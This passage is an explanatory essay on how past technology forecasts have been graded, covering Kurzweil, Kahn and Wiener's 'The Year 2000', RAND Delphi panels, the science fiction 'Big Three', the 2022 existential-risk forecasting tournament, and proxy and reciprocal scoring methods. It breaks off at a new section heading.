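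A small trial with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, compared machine grades with human ones. The trial's list of predictions included 10 of the 14 that human graders had picked out, and 7 of those 10 received the same score from both. The machine tended to grade more harshly, so the researcher adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to the human ones. This makes the machine grade more like those particular people, including in how lenient they are, but it doesn't show that their grades were right.

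*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for hindsight bias in language models, which checks whether a model's answers shift towards the true value once the model has been given it. The test is difficult to apply to Kurzweil's predictions because a modern model's training data already covers how 2009 and 2019 turned out, so there is no uninformed answer to compare. A model trained only on text from before 1999 might provide one, as well as a rough baseline.

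### What a regrading today would have to settle

A new grader should start from the book's sentences, since Wikipedia's versions sometimes change what has to be true for a prediction to count as correct. The grader must also define words such as "most" and "commonly" numerically before looking up any facts. The panel should have Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction. One reader suggested recording how many verdicts change after graders read it, which would help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about words.

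A pass or fail grade doesn't show how late a prediction was. If graders recorded the year in which each prediction came true, others could apply their own grace period and test whether Kurzweil's errors follow any pattern. For example, in 2022 Luu marked as wrong Kurzweil's prediction that computers would produce their own art and music by 2019, but programs that do both are now in everyday use.

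The grader would also have to decide whether it matters what made a prediction come true. Kurzweil expected most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. It did not, but in 2020 Covid-19 closed schools and the prediction was true for a while in many countries. Armstrong told his graders to ignore changes caused by Covid-19. Without that instruction, a grader who reads "2019" as a decade would have to count the prediction as correct, even though most pupils later went back to their classrooms.

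## What did later gradings of other technology forecasters find?

Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and his critics responded with gradings of their own. Researchers have also regraded the predictions of forecasters who had died, had retired or had no interest in the result. In most of these gradings, between a third and a half of the predictions were correct, but people who cite them disagree about whether that is respectable or poor.

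### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the American military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which established Kahn as the leading futurist of his day. The book lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 received an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for an accurate forecast.

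The panel gave its best ratings to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. It gave its worst to predictions of human hibernation, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. The panellists disagreed most about vague predictions, such as one of new techniques for keeping fit.

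The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score because he had estimated his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%. He graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close. His score differed from Albright's by about four points, whereas Kurzweil's score for his own predictions for 2009 differed from the volunteers' by 44. Hines had nothing to gain from a high score for Kahn, but he already knew Albright's result, which may have influenced his own.

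Kahn and Wiener look much worse if they were as confident as they seem to have been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) chooses the first reading because of the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", or 17% to 83%, so they must have given the first hundred a more than 83% chance.

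If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them arrived, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. Even if they meant only 65%, they would have scored 0.29. They wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applied to their broad scenarios and not to the list.

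About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to the steady improvement and falling cost of computing, which were already evident in 1967, and advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

That advice is hard to follow. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler pointed to the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. That trend looked as solid as the one in computing, but it stopped. Every entry on Kahn and Wiener's list predicts that something will happen, so Kahn and Wiener were bound to score best in whichever field advanced fastest, whether or not they understood it. By 2000 a reader had some reason to trust Kahn's next forecast about computers more than his next one about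 medicine, but in 1967 a reader would have struggled to know which part of the list to believe.

### RAND's experts and the large collections

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers far more forecasters. Muehlhauser commissioned it from a team that had done an earlier study. The team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, on subjects including population and the economy as well as technology. They could check 435 of them. A forecast with a single date counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. By that standard, 152 of the 435 succeeded, or 35%.

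Mullins also worked out a chance rate, which most graders never attempt. She imagined guessing a date for an event that was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. With the 30% allowance, the chance of a hit is

chance of a hit = (1 + 0.6 × horizon) / 59

For a ten-year forecast that is 7/59, or 12%. The average over horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%, and she compared the forecasters with that figure. But all her forecasts had horizons of at least ten years, and longer forecasts are easier to hit by luck because the allowance grows with the horizon.

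| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Chance rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate at one horizon than at another. The hit rates are almost the same, but the shorter forecasts had to pass a much stricter test. The ten-year forecasters were right almost three times as often as chance would predict, while those looking 30 years ahead may hardly have beaten chance. Kahn and Wiener are in this collection too, with 12 successes out of 32 forecasts (38%) taken from their whole book. The formula gives a chance rate of 35% for a forecast made in 1967 about 2000.

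The formula favors the guesser in one respect. It assumes that the event will certainly happen at some point in the 59 years, but many forecast events never happen.

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, published forecasts from a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Mullins's team counted 11 successes among the 61 RAND forecasts it could check, or 18%, the weakest result of any large group in the collection.

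The graders suspected that they had misunderstood some of the forecasts they counted as failures. The panel expected soldiers to be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. It also expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against particular diseases had been available for decades. The panel presumably had something more advanced in mind, but it did not say what.

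Mullins's figures don't support the claim in her summary that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. Expert panels scored 17%, below the 21% chance rate. Her test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and she looked for strong evidence against that. She found none for the experts, but that doesn't show they did better than guessing.

She also reports that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND panel, and all the "qualitative trend" forecasts came from a single report by the American space agency NASA. Another NASA report had the best score of any document with more than seven checked forecasts, 19 out of 28. NASA was forecasting technology that it would partly build itself, while RAND's experts made forecasts about subjects from weapons to vaccines. The difference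 in accuracy may therefore be due as much to the forecasters and their subjects as to their methods.

Her team's earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), covered about 300 technology forecasts. In that study, shorter horizons did go with greater accuracy. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The 2018 data contradict the claim about experts. In the main analysis, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) described something that had happened at any date, compared with 67% of forecasts based on quantitative trends. RAND supplied nearly all the experts, so this result may reflect one panel, but it still doesn't support the earlier conclusion about experts.

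Both studies also report that forecasters are as likely to name a date too early as too late. The 2018 study bases this on the 236 forecasts whose events happened, because an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare. This excludes the other 187 forecasts in the main analysis. Some of those concerned quantities such as population, where a miss can go either way. But any forecast of a technology for 2000 that still hadn't arrived in 2018 was too optimistic, so leaving such cases out hides the most optimistic errors.

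Military forecasters seem to have done better. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army's research laboratory, had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and much higher for technologies that collect and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. In 2000 Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, sorted military technologies by how much he expected each to change by 2020. When he reviewed his list in 2018, he thought it had mostly held up, but he was grading his own forecasts and his categories were loose. Military equipment also takes decades to develop and replace, so a forecaster in the 1990s could see some of the equipment of 2020 already in development.

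### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He paid a small firm, Arb Research, to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb ignored their fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, the project took about eight person-weeks and relied partly on workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to correct.

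Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (a prescient idea with no trend to go on). The table uses Karnofsky's counts and treats a rating of 4 or 5 as hard.

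| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
| Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous ones | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate, counting ambiguous ones as misses | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Hit rate on what technology could do | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Hit rate on its economic and cultural effects | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Hit rate on hard predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

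(The last three rows leave out ambiguous predictions.)

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition, and that phone screens would show documents and passages from books. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be fairly modest, which Karnofsky finds less impressive.

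Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the disease, so one of the two predictions was certain to be right.

### The quarrel over what the grades show

Karnofsky thinks Asimov looks quite impressive, Heinlein looks unserious, and Clarke is solid but hard to judge. He thinks that together they did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person does at most things. He was defending his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history against people who say nobody can predict so far ahead.

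Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Apart from Kurzweil, the futurists on Wikipedia's list whom he could score did about equally badly. The best of them, Patrick Dixon, scored 10% for a 1998 book. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Gerard O'Neill, who expected many space colonies to exist by about 2010, had made few predictions that were due, and Luu found none that had come true. The same was true of Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco. Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague to score.

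For comparison, Luu picked from memory some people who he thought had better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, but he usually bets against people who expect something dramatic. He won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by one month. His record shows that he is good at spotting exaggerated claims, but it is little evidence of whether he could foresee a new technology.

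Part of the gap between 3% and 47% comes from who was in each sample. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu picked the main subjects for their accuracy, but people usually get onto a list of futurists by making striking predictions for a living, while the three novelists made predictions on the side. One reader objected that the novelists might have become the "Big Three" partly because their ideas about the future held up. That may have helped a little, though readers mostly wanted good stories.

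Luu's stricter grading explains less of the gap in scores than he suggests. He counts near misses as misses and drops only the predictions that are truly ambiguous. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so under Luu's rule Asimov's score would be between 35% and 44%, still far above Dixon's 10%. Luu has a stronger objection to some of the predictions that Arb called unambiguously right. One was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Another said that something "may well" happen, which is true whatever happens. Others said only that an existing trend, such as worsening pollution, would continue. Luu would not have scored several of these, but he gives examples and no count, so it is unclear how far the novelists' scores would fall without them.

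Karnofsky's case depends heavily on the predictions having been hard, but Arb's difficulty ratings are a weak guide to whether they were. If the ratings worked, hard predictions should have come true less often than the others. This was true of Heinlein, who got 1 of his 17 hard predictions right, compared with 18 of the other 43. But Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their hard predictions than on the rest. Either they had real insight, or graders in 2022 could not tell what had seemed unlikely in 1964. The ratings were also unstable. Arb lowered the difficulty of Clarke's forecast that satellites would put everyone in instant contact, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

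Karnofsky says he has no benchmark for a good score. Asimov got 10 of his 21 hard predictions right. If well-informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 20% chance, he would get 10 or more right by luck only about once in 250 tries, assuming the predictions were independent. If they would have given each a 50% chance, he did no better than they would have expected. Nobody asked such people for their estimates, and the disagreement about Asimov depends on which number is closer.

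Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether people can ever say anything useful about technology 50 years ahead, and Arb's grades are decent evidence that some can. Luu wants to know whether to believe a particular futurist's next prediction, and for that a hit rate below 50% is discouraging. A reader in 1964 who believed all of Asimov's predictions would have been wrong more often than right. The grades don't support Karnofsky's further claim that modern AI forecasts are probably more reliable because more work went into them, since none of the graded forecasters put in that kind of work.

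### Reputations that moved both ways

Each of these gradings might have come out differently on another date. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. By 1968 none of this had happened, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the predictions a standard example of AI researchers' overconfidence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and computers now prove important theorems as well.

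Suppose Simon and Newell gave the chess prediction a 90% chance of coming true by 1968 and a 10% chance of coming true later, while a sceptic gave it 1% by 1968, 4% later and 95% never. When 1968 passed without a computer champion, the Bayes factor would have been 0.99/0.10, or about 10 to 1 for the sceptic. If both had spread their probability for later years in the same way, the 1997 match would have changed the factor to 0.10/0.04, or 2.5 to 1 for Simon and Newell.

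An observer was therefore right to prefer the sceptic in 1968 and to switch to Simon and Newell in 1997. But Simon and Newell still did badly. Someone who had given chess 5% by 1968 and 80% for the later years would have beaten them by 8 to 1 in the end. They were right that machines could do it, but they had put nearly all their probability on the wrong decade.

In 1968 nobody could tell from the outcome alone whether the prediction was early or wrong. A forum post called *Futurism's Track Record* suggests checking which way informed opinion moves in the meantime. Very few intellectuals in 1955 thought machines with general human-level intelligence were feasible, many more did by 1980, and the share kept growing. The post treats this as evidence for early believers such as Alan Turing and against Dreyfus. An assessor could have used this evidence in 1980, long before any of the main questions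 resolved, but it is weak because opinion about AI has also followed funding and fashion.

The hardware half of the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast has held up better than the rest. In 1988 he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could reach the same speed at lower numerical precision. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate to about 100 trillion and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Graphics cards costing about $2,000 did so in 2025.

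He also believed that machine intelligence would follow once hardware was cheap enough. In 2010 computers had the speed he had asked for but could not recognise everyday objects as reliably as a child. A fair observer could have concluded that he was right about chip prices but wrong about machine intelligence. Over the following decade, researchers made rapid progress by running neural networks, an old technique, on far more hardware, and his second belief began to look much better. His date for robots with general human abilities, around 2040, has not arrived. His correct hardware predictions all depend on the price of computing, so they count as one or two successes at most.

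### Feasibility, timing and social effects

The post on futurism's record also gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judge technical feasibility quite well but are often too optimistic about dates, and that they show little ability to predict a technology's social consequences or which products will sell. The gradings support some of these impressions better than others.

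The evidence is strongest on social effects. All three novelists were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy and culture. Of their combined predictions, 51% of those about capabilities came true, compared with 35% of those about effects, a gap too large to attribute to chance if the predictions were independent. In the collection that Mullins graded, economic forecasts did worst, at 18%, but most were about growth and output, so they are only loosely relevant to the social effects of inventions. A clearer example from Kahn and Wiener's list is automated grocery and department stores, which engineers could have built by 2000 but shoppers mostly did not want.

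The claim that forecasters judge feasibility better than timing is partly true by definition, because every event that happens on time also counts as having happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 56% of the forecast events had happened at some point and 36% had happened within the allowed time. To show that forecasters are better at judging feasibility, a grader would need to know the success rate expected by chance for each, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate for whether an invention is possible at all. The results also depend on what counts as happening. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace was wrong.

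The most consistent result is that forecasts about computing did better than the rest. This held in Albright's panel, the 300 forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied, and Kott and Perconti's military sample. The three sets covered different forecasters but the same few decades of falling computing costs, so they are not independent confirmations. Forecasters who predicted a trend correctly could still be wrong about its consequences. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005.

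## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whom to trust on long-range ones?

A forecaster who has made three 30-year predictions can also answer a hundred questions about the coming year. If skill at one-year questions carries over to 30-year ones, a good score on those hundred questions could be a reason to trust predictions that nobody can check for decades.

Short-range forecasting skill is fairly stable, as the superforecasters' repeated success showed. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the organisers of the project that found the first superforecasters asked thousands of people more than 100 questions, waited about nine months for the questions to resolve, and kept the top 2%.

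How well short-range skill predicts long-range skill depends on the correlation between them, which nobody has measured. Suppose a forecaster is two standard deviations better than average on short-range questions, and none of that is luck. If the correlation is 0.8, the forecaster's expected long-range skill is 1.6 standard deviations above average, better than about 95% of other forecasters. If the correlation is 0.2, it is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, better than about 66%.

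### The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to measure whether accuracy on short-range questions shows whom to trust on long-range ones. Between June and October, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions, some due by 2024 and others as late as 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, changed neither group's forecasts much.

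Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the mathematics olympiad.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
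|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favor of the specialists. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined factor should be roughly 3, little more than a single result would give.

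The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The specialists had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

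Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about one or the other.

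The superforecasters and specialists tied on these questions, so these results are no reason to give more weight to the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk than to the specialists' 6%. The specialists were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about such risks is common in that movement.

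### Accurate forecasters and long-range opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their opinions on long-range ones. Accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same range of views, so giving the accurate ones extra weight would produce about the same estimate of the risk. This does not show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions.

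If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the forecasters with the lowest estimates will have the best scores on the catastrophe questions, and if one does, those with the highest will. Short-range accuracy was not associated with either low or high estimates, so we already know it will not have identified the best forecasters on these questions. It could still predict who does well on the tournament's many other long-range questions, but nobody can test that until they resolve.

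Luck may also have hidden a real correlation, since 38 questions, many about things that predictably didn't happen, do a poor job of separating skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If skill accounted for a quarter of that variation, a true correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and risk estimates would appear as 0.15, and a sample of 169 people would fail to distinguish it from zero about half the time.

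In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years. The proliferation specialists, who did better on the 10- and 25-year questions, gave 29% and 40% on average, while the others gave 30% and 42%. The two groups' forecasts were nearly the same, so the specialists' better record on the shorter questions doesn't help us choose between them here either.

The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%, so a yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

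Newer evidence suggests that skill may fail to carry over between subjects as well as between horizons. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI forecasting agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, its benchmark of short-range questions. Alexander (2026), after talking to the institute's staff, writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best humans and the best AI forecasters have still underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case.

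Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Long-range forecasts depend on many such conditions.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Forecasts usually get better as the due date approaches. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed a tournament on world events and found that average accuracy rose steadily over the last twelve weeks before questions resolved. Tetlock's original study of political experts covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell the further ahead the experts looked, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. The experts also struggled to beat well-read people from other fields.

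His longer-range data, from 1988 and 1997, cover nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders, and are the best available on horizons of up to 25 years. The last column of the table gives a baseline, the Brier score of someone who knew in advance what fraction of the events would happen and gave that fraction as the probability for every question.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists | Others | Always giving the true rate |
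|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists' error on proliferation more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, but the difficulty of the questions rose even faster. Only 1 of the 42 five-year questions ended with a country declaring itself a nuclear power, against 5 of the 42 at 25 years. The specialists did no better than the baseline at five years, but their error was half the baseline's at 25 years. An assessor who scored only the five-year forecasts would have seen almost no sign of their skill. The numbers are fragile because the positive results all come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, but the problem is general. When a subject changes slowly, short-range questions about it mostly reward people for predicting that nothing will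 happen.

In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage at any horizon, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each added year as they did on the other subject. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster where expertise gave no edge at short range. This is mildly encouraging for using short-range scores to judge long-range forecasters, but it rests on a comparison of two subjects.

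Long horizons also test an ability that one-year questions never touch, which is working out how risk accumulates. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each five-year period, its chance over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than constant risk implies, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the implied figures. A forecaster could have an excellent one-year record and still make this mistake.

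Other work suggests that some distant outcomes are quite predictable. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* uses long annual records of economic variables from many countries and finds that simple statistical models are reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million prediction-market questions, with horizons from hours to years, and finds the prices highly calibrated. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes systematic errors in one direction in some highly consequential areas. These results are for statistical models and crowds rather than individual forecasters. The models also rely on annual records, which don't exist for a technology that hasn't been invented.

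Some critics think long-range forecasting is a different activity from short-range forecasting. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023), himself a forecaster, calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the 2022 tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls, because so many uncertain steps lie between now and the due date.

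Small errors on those steps compound. Suppose a technology needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones do. The overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A forecaster who puts each step at 90% gets 59%. A ten-point error is hard to detect on a one-year question, but repeated over five steps it nearly doubles the estimate.

Answers about remote risks also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the format had affected the tournament's participants less, since most had thought about probabilities or these risks before, but nobody had tested this.

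### Scoring a person by closeness to the crowd

If no outcome is available, an assessor can put the crowd's average forecast in its place, which researchers call proxy scoring. Himmelstein (2021) explained it in a talk with the example of his own unfinished dissertation. He gave himself a 15% chance of finishing by the end of 2022, and an imagined crowd of experts gave him 25%. Treating 25% as the true chance, an assessor can calculate the Brier score he should expect:

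expected score = 0.25 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.1975

(Himmelstein uses a version of the Brier score that comes out twice as large.) The same figure can be split in two:

0.25 × (1 − 0.25) + (0.15 − 0.25)² = 0.1875 + 0.01

The first part depends only on the crowd, so it is the same for everyone who answers. Ranking people by expected score therefore means ranking them by their squared distance from the crowd.

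Scoring people by how close their forecasts are to others' works well on questions that later resolve. In an experiment reported in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), everyone forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody could gain by choosing easy questions or answering late. The scores, available as soon as people had answered, reliably predicted who would prove accurate. A few people chosen this way, or even one, came close to the accuracy of a much larger crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill and ranked measures of this type second, behind actual accuracy and ahead of how people behave on a forecasting site, psychological tests and expertise.

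Proxy scoring works because a crowd's average is usually closer to the truth than most of its members are. Tetlock and colleagues found that this also held for 25-year forecasts, where averaging improved accuracy most.

When the crowd is wrong, though, proxy scoring rewards people for making the same mistake. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster had given a 40% chance to an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, and another had given 2%. The first forecast's squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3% is 0.14 and the second's is almost zero, so the second forecaster looks far better. But an AI did win gold, so their actual Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.36 and 0.96.

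Most people who disagree with everyone else are wrong, so the method will usually be right to mark them down. But an assessor can learn the crowd's view of a distant technology by averaging its forecasts, and so rarely consults an individual for that. Proxy scores are more useful for choosing whom to ask about questions the crowd hasn't answered.

### Scoring people by how well they predict other forecasters

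Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose another way to score forecasts without knowing the outcomes. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and the closest predictions win prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth oneself.

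The difficulty is that forecasters can earn the same reward by agreeing on other answers. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too to match her.

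To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities due at the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The outcome group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores against the real outcomes. The reciprocal group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The lottery group could win $100 only by chance. The median errors of the outcome and reciprocal groups were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average. The lottery group's own median was 0.34 below that average. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group.

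This is good evidence that the prizes make people try. It is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, because the questions came due within four weeks and everyone could look up the same recent data. Ideally the method would remove the need to assume that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, but it still relies on that assumption because organisers pick the panel for its short-range record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios but say the gains in information may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead.

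The treatment of dissenters follows from the mathematics of the 2021 paper. In its model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π for the prize. Her best answer is an average of the two:

answer = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to be right on average, both terms equal her own estimate, so she reports it. But if she believes the probability is 40%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report (40 + 3 × 4)/4, or 13%, and the organisers won't learn that she believed 40%.

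Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect one another to be biased. They also worry that someone who knows an obscure fact will ignore it because the other group won't know it, so they propose large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help when others would accept the fact once they found it, but not when a forecaster's colleagues have heard the argument and rejected it, which is the usual position of someone with an unpopular view of a future technology.

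An organiser can avoid much of the harm by asking forecasters for both their own probability and a prediction of what the others will say, as the 2022 tournament did. A lone dissenter who understands the other side can score perfectly on the second number without hiding the first. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In 2023 this seemed to support the lower estimates, but outcomes by 2025 showed no link between predicting others' views well and short-range accuracy. Knowing what other people think may be a different skill from knowing what will happen, or the 38 outcomes may be too few to show a link.

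### Ability tests when there is no record

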